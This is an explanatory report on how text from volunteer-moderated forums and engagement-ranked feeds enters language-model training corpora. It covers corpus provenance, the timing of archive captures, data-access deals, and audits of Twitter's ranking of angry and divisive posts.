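# Human-run and algorithm-ranked communities as sources of AI training data

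## What is being compared, and how a feed could influence a model

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly estimating which piece of text is likely to come next. It learns to do this from a corpus, a very large collection of existing text. Much of the text that people have put online is conversation, such as questions and answers, arguments, jokes and complaints. Some of it comes from human-run communities, which are forums whose members or volunteer moderators set and enforce the rules. Some comes from algorithm-ranked platforms, where software chooses and orders the posts each user sees, usually by predicting what the user will react to. Critics of ranked feeds have long argued that these feeds give people a distorted idea of what other people are like. If so, a model trained on text from those platforms might acquire the same distorted idea, and text from human-run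 communities might be better training material.

### From text to model

Pretraining is the first and by far the largest stage of training. The model receives passages from the corpus and estimates the next token (a word or part of one). A training procedure then adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the actual next token slightly more probable, and repeats this over an enormous number of tokens. The procedure does not mark passages as true or typical, and it treats both a sneer and a patient correction as text to predict. As a result, what is common in the corpus tends to become probable in the output.

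Post-training then turns the pretrained model into an assistant. One common form is instruction tuning, which trains the model on example requests with good answers. Developers can also use continual pretraining, which is more next-token training on new text, to update a trained model or adapt it to a subject. In *LLMs Can Get "Brain Rot"*, Xing, Hong and colleagues (2025) used continual pretraining to test how popular posts from Twitter (now X) affect models that were already assistants.

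A platform's text can influence a model more at some stages of training than at others. In pretraining from scratch, the rest of the web may dilute it, as Xing and colleagues point out, but a corpus used to update an existing model can contain little else. Outsiders mostly cannot tell how much of a commercial model's training text comes from such platforms, because companies seldom publish the text's provenance, the record of where it came from, how it was selected and what happened to it before training. Xing and colleagues estimate that social and user-written material makes up about 17 per cent of The Pile, a public corpus of 825 gibibytes.

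### Who enforces the rules, and what orders the posts

"Human-run" describes who enforces a site's rules, and "algorithm-ranked" describes what orders its posts. A site can combine almost any type of enforcement with almost any type of ordering.

The word "algorithm" is too broad to distinguish one way of ordering posts from another, since sorting by date is also an algorithm. Engagement ranking orders posts by how likely a user is to react to them. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) draws on a day-long workshop with 18 participants from platforms and research institutions. It defines engagement as any action a user takes on an item, from a click or a like to the time spent looking at it.

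X (2026) documents such a system for its For You feed. Software gathers candidate posts, partly from accounts the user follows and partly from the platform at large. A model then takes the user's past reactions and estimates, for each candidate, the probability of fifteen actions, among them liking, replying, reposting, lingering on the post and blocking its author. The score is a weighted sum:

score = Σ (weight of action × probability of action)

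Likes and reposts have positive weights, while blocks, mutes and reports have negative ones. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a like has weight 1 and a reply has weight 10. A post with a 10 per cent chance of a like and a 1 per cent chance of a reply scores 0.2. A post with a 4 per cent chance of a like and a 5 per cent chance of a reply scores 0.54 and ranks above it, although fewer people would like it.

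Twitter had released an earlier formula of this type, the first from a major platform according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* The ranking keeps changing. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Changes X Algorithm Again To Focus on Read Time* (2026) reported that in October 2026 X was developing models to better predict viewing time and whether users finish reading, with uncertain effects on what users see. A collection of posts from several years may therefore reflect several ranking algorithms.

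Vote ranking, by contrast, orders posts by readers' up and down votes, without a separate forecast for each viewer. A chronological feed shows posts from followed accounts, newest first. Older forums work similarly, moving the thread with the latest reply to the top. Some familiar sites fit these categories as follows.

| Site | Who enforces the rules | What mainly orders the posts |
|---|---|---|
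| Stack Exchange (questions and answers) | Elected volunteers and experienced users, with company staff above them | Votes on answers |
| r/AskHistorians (a strict community on Reddit) | Volunteer moderators, with company staff above them | Votes within a thread; Reddit's feed outside it |
| A traditional hobby forum | The owner and a few trusted members | Time of the latest reply |
| Mastodon (a network of independent servers) | The administrators of each server | Time of posting |
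| 4chan (an anonymous message board) | Volunteers and site staff, with few rules | Time of the latest reply |
| X | The company | Predicted reactions, in the For You feed |
| Facebook | The company, plus volunteers inside groups | Predicted reactions, adjusted by other scores |

Human-run communities are not necessarily wholesome. Volunteers do much of the policing on 4chan, and no model predicts what a visitor will like, yet the site is notorious for abuse. A reply moves a thread back to the top, so a post that provokes replies stays in view. Replies count as engagement under the definition above, so even a plain forum responds to engagement after the fact, though it doesn't predict it. Ranked feeds, meanwhile, generally use more than engagement. Cunningham and colleagues report that most platforms also put substantial weight on quality scores, and Facebook has used such scores against clickbait.

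Reddit is the hardest to classify as either human-run or algorithm-ranked. Volunteers run each subreddit (a community devoted to one subject), write its rules and delete what breaks them, while company staff enforce a smaller set of rules across the whole site. Readers' votes determine the order of comments. Cunningham and colleagues count Reddit, since 2021, among the large platforms that have moved to ranking by predicted engagement, along with Facebook, LinkedIn, Instagram and Twitter. A comment in r/AskHistorians, where moderators delete answers that lack depth, may therefore have passed strict moderation and then received half its upvotes from readers sent there by a recommendation system.

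Comparing Stack Exchange with X therefore cannot isolate the effect of moderation, because the sites also differ in how they order posts and in much else. Xing and colleagues note that Reddit organises discussion by subject and in threads, and may contain longer arguments than X, though it also has low-quality text. Cleaner comparisons change one thing, such as comparing a strict and a lax subreddit on similar subjects, which share Reddit's votes and feed, or a ranked and a newest-first feed on X, which share the company's rules.

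### Three routes from a feed to a corpus

If ranking distorts what a platform's users see, the distortion can affect a model only by entering its training corpus. It could enter through selection, production or labelling.

Selection means that popular posts are more likely to end up in the collection. Journalists quote a post that has spread widely, other sites copy it, and lists of trending posts link to it. A crawler working through the open web may pick it up several times and never reach the posts that surrounded it. Deleting the duplicates does not add the missing posts.

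A full archive of a platform, by contrast, holds each post once, whether or not anybody saw it. Xing and colleagues worked from about a million public tweets posted from 2021 to 2023. About 43 per cent had no likes, retweets, replies or quotes, and under 3 per cent had more than 500 of these reactions. A collector who drew posts in proportion to their reactions would never pick a post that had none, whereas a copy of the whole set would contain about fifteen such posts for every one with more than 500 reactions.

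These shares come from one collection and may reflect how its compilers gathered tweets. A high reaction count does not prove that the ranker made a post popular. Xing and colleagues note that an account with a large following can make a poorly written post popular, and a post without reactions may still have had readers. Archives seldom record which posts the software showed to which users, so researchers usually cannot rebuild the feeds from them.

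Production is the feed's effect on what people write. People who get likes for a certain tone learn to use it, and a ranker affects how many likes a post can get by controlling how many people see it. In *How social learning amplifies moral outrage expression in online social networks*, Brady, McLoughlin and colleagues followed 7,331 Twitter users through 12.7 million tweets. They used a classifier to detect moral outrage, roughly anger or disgust at a perceived wrong, with blame attached. After adjusting for factors such as how often a user tweeted and how many followers they had, they found that a doubling of the likes and shares for a user's outraged tweets predicted 2 to 3 per cent more outrage from that user the next day. The effect was small, and smaller still for people with longer histories on the platform, perhaps because they had already done most of their learning. It would be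 a mistake to compound the 2 to 3 per cent day after day.

Two experiments with 120 participants each make a causal reading more plausible. In a mock version of Twitter, participants repeatedly chose between an outraged and a neutral tweet to post, with an incentive to collect likes. When outrage earned more likes, they chose it increasingly often. Participants who had first scrolled through a feed in which nine of the twelve tweets were outraged also tended to start by posting outrage, before they had received any feedback.

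Brady and colleagues did not vary a ranking algorithm in this work. They infer that ranking plays a role because a feed determines how many people see a post. The inference is reasonable, but users would learn much the same lesson from likes in a chronological feed, and Stack Exchange users presumably learn lessons of their own from upvotes. Social feedback in general can act through production, and ranking may amplify that feedback.

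Labelling brings popularity back in after collection. A corpus builder usually wants a quality filter, a rule or classifier that decides which documents enter, and an easy one is to keep only answers whose votes put them above a certain score. Cunningham and colleagues classify an upvote as engagement, something that a viewer did. They reserve "quality" for a score that doesn't depend on who is viewing the item, such as a toxicity rating. A score filter treats engagement as if it were quality, and how much harm that does must depend on the community. Voters on a programming site can test an answer by running the code, while those under a political post may be cheering for their side. Many of the workshop's participants had found that quality scores and predicted engagement conflict, and some added that the conflict was stronger for political and health content. Votes also depend on how many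 people saw the post, so a score filter can carry a ranker's decisions into a corpus that began as a complete archive.

A developer can avoid selection by copying the whole archive and labelling by ignoring the scores. Neither step removes the influence of production, because people had already adapted their writing when they posted it. To measure how much each route contributes, researchers need ablations, which are experiments that remove or change one ingredient and hold the rest fixed.

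### Distorted norms and three other outcomes

A norm is what people in a group commonly do, or what they commonly approve of. These can differ. For example, many drivers who speed also disapprove of speeding. A distorted norm is a picture of what people do or approve of that differs from what they report in a representative survey. Surveys are imperfect because respondents don't always answer candidly, but they include people who never post.

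Robertson, del Rosario and Van Bavel, in a 2024 review whose abstract appears in beSpacific's *Small fraction of hyperactive social media users*, argue that norms on social media tend to be more extreme than offline norms and so give people false beliefs about each other. Ranking may not be the only cause. Van Bavel, quoted in Birchtree's *It's just a slice*, attributes roughly 97 per cent of political tweets to 10 per cent of users. On those figures, the average user in that 10 per cent writes about 290 times as many political tweets as the average user outside it. A complete, unranked archive would contain the same imbalance.

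Readers also misjudge the posts they do see. In *Overperception of moral outrage in online social networks*, Brady, Luo and colleagues compared how much outrage Twitter users said they felt with how much observers inferred from their tweets. The observers inferred more outrage than the users reported. An ordinary corpus contains the tweets but not the users' reports, so a model trained on it has no direct way to correct for that gap.

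People who say that social media is bad for models often confuse distorted norms with lower capability, toxicity and partisan lean. Lower capability means worse performance on tasks with right answers, such as school science questions, and the training experiment of Xing and colleagues is mainly about that. Toxicity means insulting, threatening or hateful text, which is a narrower category than unpleasant text. When Xing and colleagues had a language model sort tweets into high-quality and junk, the high-quality tweets were more negative in sentiment on average, partly because they included long political commentary. Their average toxicity score was still less than a third of the junk tweets' score.

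Partisan lean is the direction, left or right, in which a text or a model tends politically. It differs from affective polarization, which is the gap between how warmly people feel towards their own political side and towards the other, and from a distorted norm. Suppose that in a representative survey 10 per cent of each party's voters approve of breaking off contact with relatives who vote for the other side, and that a model estimates the share at 40 per cent for both parties. The model has a distorted norm, but its answer shows no partisan lean because the error is the same for both parties. It could be polite and good at science and still be badly wrong about people. Another model could lean clearly to the left on policy and still estimate public opinion to within a point or two. Filtering insults out of a corpus would not help the first model if it was misled by calm, well-written text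 that exaggerated how much the two parties hate each other.

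## Establish where community text came from

To trace a piece of community text, a researcher has to find out which site it came from, how it reached the collector, when the collector captured it, which fields came with it (score, removal status, author and place in the thread) and how it was filtered afterward. A list of sources such as "Reddit, web pages, code" doesn't have enough detail to show what kind of community text a model learned from. The answers also affect how to interpret one another. Without the capture time, for example, a researcher can't tell whether a comment has a score of 1 because readers ignored it or because the collector copied it two minutes after it was posted.

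### What open corpora disclose

The Pile shows why the route matters. Xing and colleagues estimate that 17.24 per cent of the corpus is social and user-written text, but they don't list the components they counted. *The Pile* (Gao, Biderman and colleagues, 2021) gives a weight for each of the corpus's 22 components. Xing and colleagues probably counted these five, whose weights add up to exactly 17.24 per cent: OpenWebText2 (10.01 per cent), Stack Exchange (5.13), chat logs about the Ubuntu operating system (0.88), comments from the link-sharing site Hacker News (0.62) and YouTube subtitles (0.60).

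More than half of the total is OpenWebText2, which consists of outside web pages that Reddit users linked to in well-scored posts. Redditors helped to choose these pages, but for the most part other people wrote them. Subtitles are a written record of speech. That leaves about 6.6 per cent of the mixture as text that members of a community wrote to each other, and none of it comes from a platform that orders posts by predicted engagement. The 17 per cent figure is therefore poor evidence that The Pile is full of viral posts. (Its general web pages, another 18 per cent, may include some forum pages and copied tweets that nobody has counted.)

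The weights also depend on repetition. Gao and colleagues included Stack Exchange twice, which raised its share from 3.9 per cent of the raw text to 5.13 per cent of the mixture. Shares of documents and tokens can differ even more. *Dolma* (Soldaini, Kinney and colleagues, 2024) describes an open corpus of three trillion tokens from the Allen Institute for AI. Reddit supplies 8.6 per cent of the documents but only 2.9 per cent of the tokens, because posts are short. The paper lists 89 billion Reddit tokens in its summary table but 80 billion in its text, so the amount is somewhat uncertain even in a carefully documented corpus.

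Dolma's Reddit portion is the best documented source here. The posts date from December 2005 to March 2023 and came through Pushshift, a third-party archive of Reddit. Soldaini and colleagues dropped comments under 500 characters, submissions (the posts that open a thread) under 400, and comments with a score below 3. They also dropped posts that their authors had deleted or marked as adult, posts that moderators had removed, and everything from 26,123 banned or adult subreddits. They discarded the thread structure after a trial with small models favoured treating each submission and comment as a separate document. As a result, a document can contain a long rebuttal without the claim it rebuts. The dataset is also cleaner than the Reddit that visitors saw at the time, because the company closed many of the excluded communities only after years of activity.

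Later corpora from the same institute name fewer community sources. The pretraining mix in *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) takes academic papers, mathematics and Wikipedia from Dolma but leaves out its Reddit portion, and over 95 per cent of the mix comes from the web. *Olmo 3* (2025) lists no forum or social media source in Dolma 3 Mix, the 5.9 trillion tokens used to pretrain the Olmo 3 models. Common Crawl, a public archive of web crawls, supplies 76.1 per cent of the mix. That portion almost certainly contains forum pages, but the developers sorted web pages by topic, such as politics or software, and not by format, such as article or discussion. An outsider would have to classify the pages by format or web address to find the forum share.

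Reddit text appears again in Olmo 3's midtraining, a shorter stage of about 100 billion tokens between the main pretraining run and post-training. A dataset called Reddit To Flashcards supplies 5.9 per cent of these tokens. To make it, the developers picked academically relevant subreddits and used GPT-4o-mini to rewrite submissions and their comments as multiple-choice questions. The rewriting may keep facts from the discussions, but it presumably removes the members' tone and ways of disagreeing.

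| Corpus | Named source of community text | Share of the corpus | Form in which it enters |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Pile | Stack Exchange, Ubuntu chat, Hacker News | 6.6% of bytes, after repeats | Questions with answers, chat logs, comment threads |
| Dolma | Reddit | 2.9% of tokens | Separate posts and comments |
| OLMo 2 pretraining mix | None | Not measured | Whatever forum pages the web data contains |
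| Dolma 3 Mix | None | Not measured | Whatever forum pages the web data contains |
| Olmo 3 midtraining mix | Reddit | 5.9% of tokens | Multiple-choice questions written by a model |

Outside researchers can examine the text in open corpora. Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), for example, sampled The Pile and Dolma 3 for political leaning in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* This is rarely possible with commercial models. Soldaini and colleagues found that the developers of GPT-4, PaLM 2 and Claude had disclosed little or nothing about their data, not even its size, and that the developers of Llama 2, Mistral and Qwen had released models without the training text. Since August 2025, European Union law has required developers of new general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content, including the largest web domains they crawled.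 This list can show that a developer used a forum, but not which threads the developer took or how it filtered them.

### Why the time of capture matters

Much research on Reddit text relies on Pushshift. Baumgartner, Zannettou and colleagues (2020), in *The Pushshift Reddit Dataset*, describe 651,778,198 submissions and 5,601,331,385 comments from June 2005 to April 2019, with updates in real time. Each comment's record includes its author, its text, its score, the comment or submission it replies to, and two times that together give the delay:

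capture delay = time of retrieval − time of posting

A short delay preserves what people wrote but not what happened to it afterwards. Suppose a collector copies a comment four minutes after it appears, when only its author's automatic vote counts towards its score. Dolma's minimum of 3 would exclude that comment even if 500 readers went on to upvote it. A filter on removal has the opposite weakness. It can exclude only what moderators had removed by the time of capture, so anything they removed an hour later stays in the corpus and looks approved. (Even a late score is approximate, because Reddit slightly alters the scores it displays in order to frustrate spam bots.)

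*Hybrid Approaches to Detect Comments Violating Macro Norms on Reddit* (2019) used this delay to recover comments that moderators had taken down. The researchers saved comments as people posted them, requested each one from Reddit again after 24 hours, and looked up the missing ones in their own log. Over ten months in 2016 and 2017 they collected 4,605,947 removed comments. Baumgartner and colleagues counted more than a million comments a day on Reddit at the time, so the removed comments were probably no more than about 1.5 per cent of the total. An archive that saved comments on arrival and never checked them again would have kept all the removed ones.

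If a post is copied after it was deleted or removed, the copy usually has a placeholder instead of the text. *Bottom-up systems at scale* (2024) uses a Pushshift copy covering 2011 to 2020, in which a removed comment's text reads "[removed]", and counts these markers to measure how much moderators enforce their rules. The count misses comments that moderators removed after Pushshift had copied them. *Nobody Wants to Work Anymore* (2022) took about 12.1 million comments from r/antiwork, a subreddit critical of work, and discarded 3.9 per cent as either placeholders or the output of bots. According to *The anatomy of Reddit* (2018), a review of Reddit research, Reddit now marks an author's deletion differently from a moderator's removal, but it is unclear how it marked them in the early years. The review also cites an estimate that around 25 per cent of the data comes from accounts that no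 longer exist, and these posts have lost their author's name.

When an archive captures comments can decide the result of a comparison between human-run and algorithm-ranked text. If moderation improves a community's text, it does so partly by removing some of it. An archive that captures comments in their first minutes includes the text that moderators later remove, so a researcher who trains a model on it is testing the community without much of its moderation. Training on a later capture is also valid, but it tests the text that moderators kept.

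Some researchers use the later version of a post. *AITA Generating Moral Judgements of the Crowd with Reasoning* (2023) drew on a subreddit where people describe a quarrel and readers judge who was at fault. It collected 1.6 million post identifiers from Pushshift, then fetched the text and comments from Reddit itself. Fetching the text later gives scores more time to settle and moderators more time to act, but it loses whatever has disappeared in the meantime. Dropping posts that had no verdict and fewer than two comments left 817,661.

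Archives also have gaps. In 2015, Pushshift's founder, Jason Baumgartner, released a collection as "every publicly available Reddit comment", but Gaffney and Matias (2018) found substantial parts missing in *Caveat emptor, computational social science*. One estimate cited in *The anatomy of Reddit* is that 0.043 per cent of comments and 0.65 per cent of submissions up to February 2016 are missing. Gaffney and Matias rate the risk from these gaps as strong for studies of users' histories or networks, and lower for machine learning that doesn't claim to be representative. Most training runs fall into the lower-risk group, but a claim that one community's norms differ from another's does not, because it depends on each sample representing its community.

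Gaps can also coincide with unusual events. Pushshift collected no comments from 25 to 27 January 2021, while Reddit users were driving up GameStop's share price. *From Reddit to Wall Street* (2021) describes filling the gap with 322,773 comments fetched directly from Reddit. Those days may look better moderated than the rest of the archive simply because the researchers copied them later.

Web crawls raise the same issue but provide less information to settle it. A saved forum page may show scores and names, but text extraction either removes them or leaves them as unlabelled text. The Olmo 3 developers kept the most recently crawled version in each group of near-identical pages. If two crawls saved the same forum thread, this rule would tend to keep the copy that moderators had had more time to clean up.

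On X, the main risk is that reaction counts were recorded too early. The comparison group in Xing and colleagues' main experiment consisted of long tweets with no recorded reactions. A tweet copied straight after posting may have a count of zero and still go viral later. Researchers can't rule this out if a dataset includes counts but not the time of retrieval.

### Who can collect what

Most of Dolma's sources date from a period when anyone with enough storage could copy Reddit. That period ended in 2023, when Reddit began charging for large-scale access and cut off Pushshift, later restoring it for moderators only. Old copies still circulate. For example, *Weaker Coherence, Weaker Reciprocity* (2026) compares Reddit with Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, using Pushshift-derived files from Academic Torrents, a file-sharing service for researchers. Researchers can still use such copies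 to study past discussions, but the copies don't come with Reddit's permission to train a commercial model.

Reddit now sells access to its users' posts. Its prospectus for the 2024 share listing put the total value of its first data licences at $203 million, over terms of two to three years, so the shortest were due to expire in early 2026. Google signed in early 2024 for about $60 million a year, according to Reuters, and OpenAI signed that May. In June 2025 Reddit sued Anthropic, alleging that Anthropic's software kept visiting the site after the company said it had stopped. Anthropic disputed this. In October 2025 Reddit sued the search company Perplexity and three data-scraping firms, alleging that they had taken Reddit posts from Google's search results. Both suits are about how the defendants got the text, and neither depends on Reddit owning the copyright in its users' posts.

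Stack Exchange users publish under a Creative Commons licence that lets anyone reuse their posts with credit and under the same licence. The company nevertheless signed agreements in 2024 to give Google and OpenAI structured access to the posts. That year it also moved its public data dump to its own site and began asking people who download it to agree not to train language models on it. Earlier copies, including the one in The Pile, came without that condition.

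The large algorithm-ranked platforms mostly reserve their text for their own AI training. X's terms have allowed it to train AI models on users' posts since November 2024. Since March 2025, X has belonged to the same group as xAI, which makes the Grok models. X's developer rules have forbidden others to train foundation models on its posts since June 2025. Meta trains its models on public posts from Facebook and Instagram. In May 2025, it extended this to posts by adults in the European Union, who have a right to object.

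Developers without a contract or a platform of their own depend on the open web, where more sites are restricting crawlers. In *Consent in Crisis* (2024), Longpre and colleagues of the Data Provenance Initiative, a group that audits training data, studied the robots.txt files of about 14,000 web domains. These files tell crawlers which parts of a site they may visit. Restrictions added in a single year covered about 5 per cent of all tokens in C4, a widely used web corpus, and about 28 per cent of those from its most important and best-maintained sources. Crawlers can ignore robots.txt, so the figures measure how much text is off limits to developers who comply.

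The kind of community a developer can train on therefore depends heavily on access. Google and OpenAI have paid for text from volunteer-moderated sites, while xAI and Meta own large stores of text from ranked feeds. Open projects have old archives and whatever forum pages crawlers can still reach. If Grok and Gemini were found to describe the public differently, that would be weak evidence about the effect of ranking, because the models also differ in the rest of their training data and in their post-training.

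### Posts that people did not write

Text collected from an online community may not have been written by its members. Sun and colleagues, in *Are We in the AI-Generated Text World Already?* (2024), ran a detector over posts from three sites between January 2022 and October 2024. The share it attributed to AI rose from about 2 to 37 per cent on the publishing site Medium and from about 2 to 39 per cent on the question site Quora, but only from 1.3 to 2.5 per cent on Reddit. In late 2024 the detection company Originality AI judged that more than half of the longer English-language posts on LinkedIn were probably AI-written.

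These figures are consistent with the idea that volunteer moderators keep machine-written text out, but they don't prove it. Medium pays some of its writers and LinkedIn posts help people find work, so users of both sites have reasons to produce polished text quickly. Detectors also make mistakes, especially on short or edited posts, and models have improved a lot since 2024. Active moderation can also fail. In April 2025, the moderators of r/changemyview, a debating community on Reddit, revealed that University of Zurich researchers had secretly posted more than 1,700 AI-written comments there over several months.

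Automated accounts are an older problem, and estimates of how common they are depend on the definition. *Online Human-Bot Interactions* (Varol et al., 2017) estimated that between 9 and 15 per cent of active Twitter accounts behaved like bots. Twitter told investors for years that false or spam accounts made up less than 5 per cent of its daily users. On Reddit, many bots help moderators, for example by posting a community's rules. Most identify themselves as bots, so they are easy to filter out, unlike accounts that pretend to be people.

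Only the platform can see who voted, so outsiders can rarely measure how common vote manipulation is, but they can measure the effect of a false vote. Muchnik, Aral and Taylor (2013), in *Social Influence Bias*, gave randomly chosen new comments on a news-sharing site a single upvote. On average, those comments ended with scores 25 per cent higher than untreated ones, because later readers followed the early vote. The same effect influences which text is selected when training data is chosen by score, and a few purchased votes in the first minutes may be enough to lift a comment above a low threshold.

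An early capture date also offers some protection against chatbot text. The Pile predates ChatGPT, and Dolma's Reddit posts end about four months after its release, so neither can contain much text from modern chatbots. Dolma 3's web pages run to the end of 2024, so they lack this protection.

### A worked provenance record

The two records below are invented, including every name, date and number. The first describes a thread where someone asks which glue to use on an outdoor table, and the second describes a joke about airline food that spread widely.

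| Item | Forum thread (invented) | Viral post (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| Source | A woodworking subreddit with volunteer moderators | A public account on X |
| What ordered it | Votes within the thread; Reddit's feed outside it | Predicted reactions in the For You feed; version of the ranker unknown |
| Collection route | Live archive, then a second request to Reddit | Third-party dataset from a file-sharing site |
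| Date of posting | 3 March 2022 | 14 June 2022 |
| Date of capture | Within four minutes of each comment; again on 2 April 2022 | Once, on 9 January 2023 |
| Score | Best answer: 1 at first capture, 212 at second | 48,000 likes, 9,100 reposts, 2,300 replies, 1,700 quotes |
| Removal status | All 14 comments present at first; by April moderators had removed two and an author had deleted one | Still public at capture; the dataset omits posts that had already gone |
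| Author | A code in place of the username | A code in place of the username, plus follower count |
| Thread | Parent of every comment recorded | Replies not collected |
| Later filtering | At least 500 characters and a score of 3 | Exact duplicates dropped |
| Text that enters the corpus | No comments from the first capture; four from the second | The post, once |
| Still unknown | How many voters came from Reddit's feed; whether a chatbot helped with any answer | How many people saw the post; whether anyone bought reactions |

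The capture date can matter a lot, since the same filter keeps nothing from the forum thread's March capture and four answers from its April capture. With both captures, a researcher can also compare the two removed comments with those that stayed. The viral post's record shows that it was popular, but without a log of who saw it and how it reached them, a researcher cannot tell whether the ranker made it popular. Researchers who train a model on such posts can therefore study how popular text affects it, but they cannot attribute any effect to the ranking.

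## Measure what engagement ranking changes

Reaction counts alone can't show what a ranker did, so researchers compare a person's ranked and chronological feeds at the same moment. They can also randomly assign people to one feed or the other for several weeks and then ask them what they think.

Ranking could change the posts in a feed, the people who read them, or what people write afterwards. Only the last of these would change a complete archive of posts, but most of the strong evidence is about feeds and readers.

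### From scores to feeds

An engagement ranker scores a post by multiplying the probability of each reaction by a weight and adding the results. The probabilities come from models trained on the platform's records of who reacted to which posts, and company staff choose the weights. In the weights that Twitter published in 2023, a like counted half as much as a retweet. According to *What can we learn from Twitter's open source algorithm*, by NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics, a reply counted as much as 27 retweets, and a reply that the post's author answered counted as much as 75. Other accounts put a plain reply at 13.5, perhaps because Twitter edited the file soon after releasing it. With the higher figure, raising the probability of a reply by one percentage point added as much to a post's score as raising the probability of a like by 54 points.

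The formula has no term for anger, but if people react more to hostile posts, a model trained on reactions will learn to predict this and score those posts highly. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2021 analysis of Facebook and Twitter in which users shared posts about the opposing political side about twice as often as posts about their own.

Outsiders can't work out the size of this effect from the formula. As the Knight First Amendment Institute pointed out, Twitter withheld the trained models and their training data for privacy reasons, so nobody outside the company could run the ranker and see what it favoured. The weights also change often. In *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, Mick reports that the penalty for a predicted "not interested" response rose from 43.2 points in August 2026 to 55.72 in December, when a like was worth 0.708.

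Scores can also depend on things other than reactions. Twitter's 2023 code multiplied the scores of posts from paying subscribers by two to four, and most large platforms add quality scores. Comparing a ranked feed with a chronological one therefore measures the combined effect of everything the ranker does at that time, not just the effect of the engagement predictions.

### What Twitter's ranker selected

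*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) made this comparison with 806 US Twitter users in February 2023. Each participant installed a browser extension that copied the first ten posts of their ranked feed while hiding the page from them. At the same time, the researchers fetched the ten newest posts from the accounts that the person followed. On average, 2.35 posts appeared in both sets. Participants then rated all the posts from both feeds in a single random order. Some came back for later rounds, which brought the total to 1,730 pairs of feeds.

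For each post, participants rated how angry, sad, anxious and happy the author seemed, how the post made them feel, and whether they wanted to see posts like it. If they judged a post to be about a political or social issue, they also rated its political leaning, any hostility towards the other side, and how it made them feel about people on the left and the right. The researchers averaged each participant's ratings within each feed and expressed the difference in standard deviations:

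effect = (ranked average − chronological average) ÷ SD of participants' chronological averages

Posts in the ranked feed seemed angrier, by 0.47 SD. The effects for sadness and anxiety were about half as large, and happiness hardly differed. Partisanship and out-group animosity (hostility from one political side towards the other) each rose by 0.24 SD. Partisanship here is a post's distance from the political centre in either direction, so this result doesn't show that the ranker favoured left or right.

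Political posts made up about the same share of the ranked and chronological feeds, so the ranker mainly changed which political posts people saw. Participants found anger in 62 per cent of the political posts in the ranked feed, compared with 52 per cent in the chronological feed. They found out-group animosity in 44 per cent of the political posts in the ranked feed and 37 per cent in the chronological feed.

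Posts from the ranked feed made participants feel angrier (0.27 SD) and worse about their political out-group (0.17 SD) than posts from the chronological feed, but slightly happier. Participants valued the ranked posts slightly more overall, by 0.06 SD, but valued the political ones less, by 0.18 SD. Of the political posts, 22 per cent in the ranked feed and 16 per cent in the chronological feed were of a kind they didn't want to see. Twitter's own tests had found that people spent more time on the ranked feed, so time spent was a poor guide to whether they wanted its political posts.

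To test whether the ranker was giving people what they wanted, Milli and colleagues took each participant's roughly twenty posts and picked the ten that the person said they most wanted to see. Anger in these posts was only 0.11 SD higher than in the chronological feed. But the selection was also biased, with fewer posts from the other side and less hostility towards the reader's own side, while hostility towards the other side stayed about as common as in the ranked feed.

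Readers can misjudge an author's anger, so Milli and colleagues also had GPT-4 rate the posts. In its ratings, anger rose by 0.55 SD, which makes the result less likely to depend on participants' own political views. GPT-4 learned from what people write, however, so it could make the same mistakes they do. If both overestimated anger by the same amount in each feed, the difference between the feeds would still be real.

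A more serious problem is that a chronological feed is a skewed sample of Twitter, giving the most space to the accounts that post most often, which tend to be news organisations. Reuters appeared 532 times in the chronological feeds and only 14 times in the ranked ones. Replacing news agency headlines with posts by individuals would probably make a feed angrier even if the ranker did not favour the angriest individuals. The published averages don't separate these two explanations.

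February 2023 was also an unusual time to study Twitter. Elon Musk's posts appeared 1,387 times in the ranked feeds and 151 times in the chronological ones, and during the study the technology newsletter Platformer alleged that Twitter had artificially boosted his posts. Musk denied this. The study's participants were more likely to be Democrats (56 per cent) than Twitter users in a large national survey (43 per cent). The study gives good evidence of how the ranker changed these participants' feeds that month, but its figures may not apply to other years or platforms.

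### What a shift of 0.47 SD means

A normal distribution (the familiar bell curve) gives a rough idea of how large this effect is. Suppose we call a feed "very angry" if its average anger rating exceeds a cut-off that 5 per cent of chronological feeds pass. On a normal curve, this cut-off is 1.645 SD above the mean. If ranking raises every feed by 0.47 SD, the cut-off is only 1.175 SD above the new mean:

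share above the cut-off = 1 − Φ(1.645 − 0.47) = 1 − Φ(1.175) ≈ 12 per cent

Here Φ(x) is the share of a normal distribution below x. A moderate change in the average can therefore more than double the number of extreme cases.

Engagement ranking raised anger by an average of 0.19 points on a five-step scale from 0 (no anger) to 4 (extreme anger). The study's SD, about 0.40, measures how much participants' feed averages differ from each other, so the increase is 0.47 SD for feeds. Individual posts vary far more than averages do. The published ratings imply an SD of about 0.89 for single posts, which makes the same increase only 0.21 SD. It would therefore be a mistake to apply the 0.47 SD to single posts and conclude that ranking raises the share of very angry ones from 5 to 12 per cent.

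For posts, there is no need to assume a bell curve, because Milli and colleagues published the share that received each rating.

| Anger that readers saw in a post | Chronological feed | Ranked feed | Ranked ÷ chronological |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any | 18.4% | 26.0% | 1.4 |
| Moderate or extreme | 5.8% | 9.6% | 1.7 |
| Extreme | 2.0% | 3.3% | 1.7 |

Applying the 0.47 SD shift to posts would have predicted that 13.7 per cent of ranked posts were moderately or extremely angry. The correct shift of 0.21 SD predicts 8.7 per cent, which is much closer to the actual 9.6 per cent but not exact, because the ratings don't follow a bell curve. About four-fifths of chronological posts showed no anger, and no post can score below zero. Participants' averages don't follow a bell curve either, as their mean of 0.35 is less than one SD above zero, so the 12 per cent figure for feeds is also approximate.

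In a training corpus built from the top of these ranked feeds, about one post in ten would be at least moderately angry, compared with about one in seventeen in a corpus built from the chronological feeds. Most of the text in either corpus would show no anger.

### Audits with different results

In several later audits of X, the ranker favoured hostile material. *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (2026) reviews work that found more emotional, toxic and low-credibility posts in the ranked timeline. In *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (2026), toxic posts made up 3.9 per cent of the chronological feed and were 39 per cent more common in the For You feed, which implies a share of about 5.4 per cent. The size of the increase is very uncertain, with a confidence interval of 14 to 70 per cent. Right-leaning posts were also more common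 in the For You feed, but left-leaning posts showed no significant increase.

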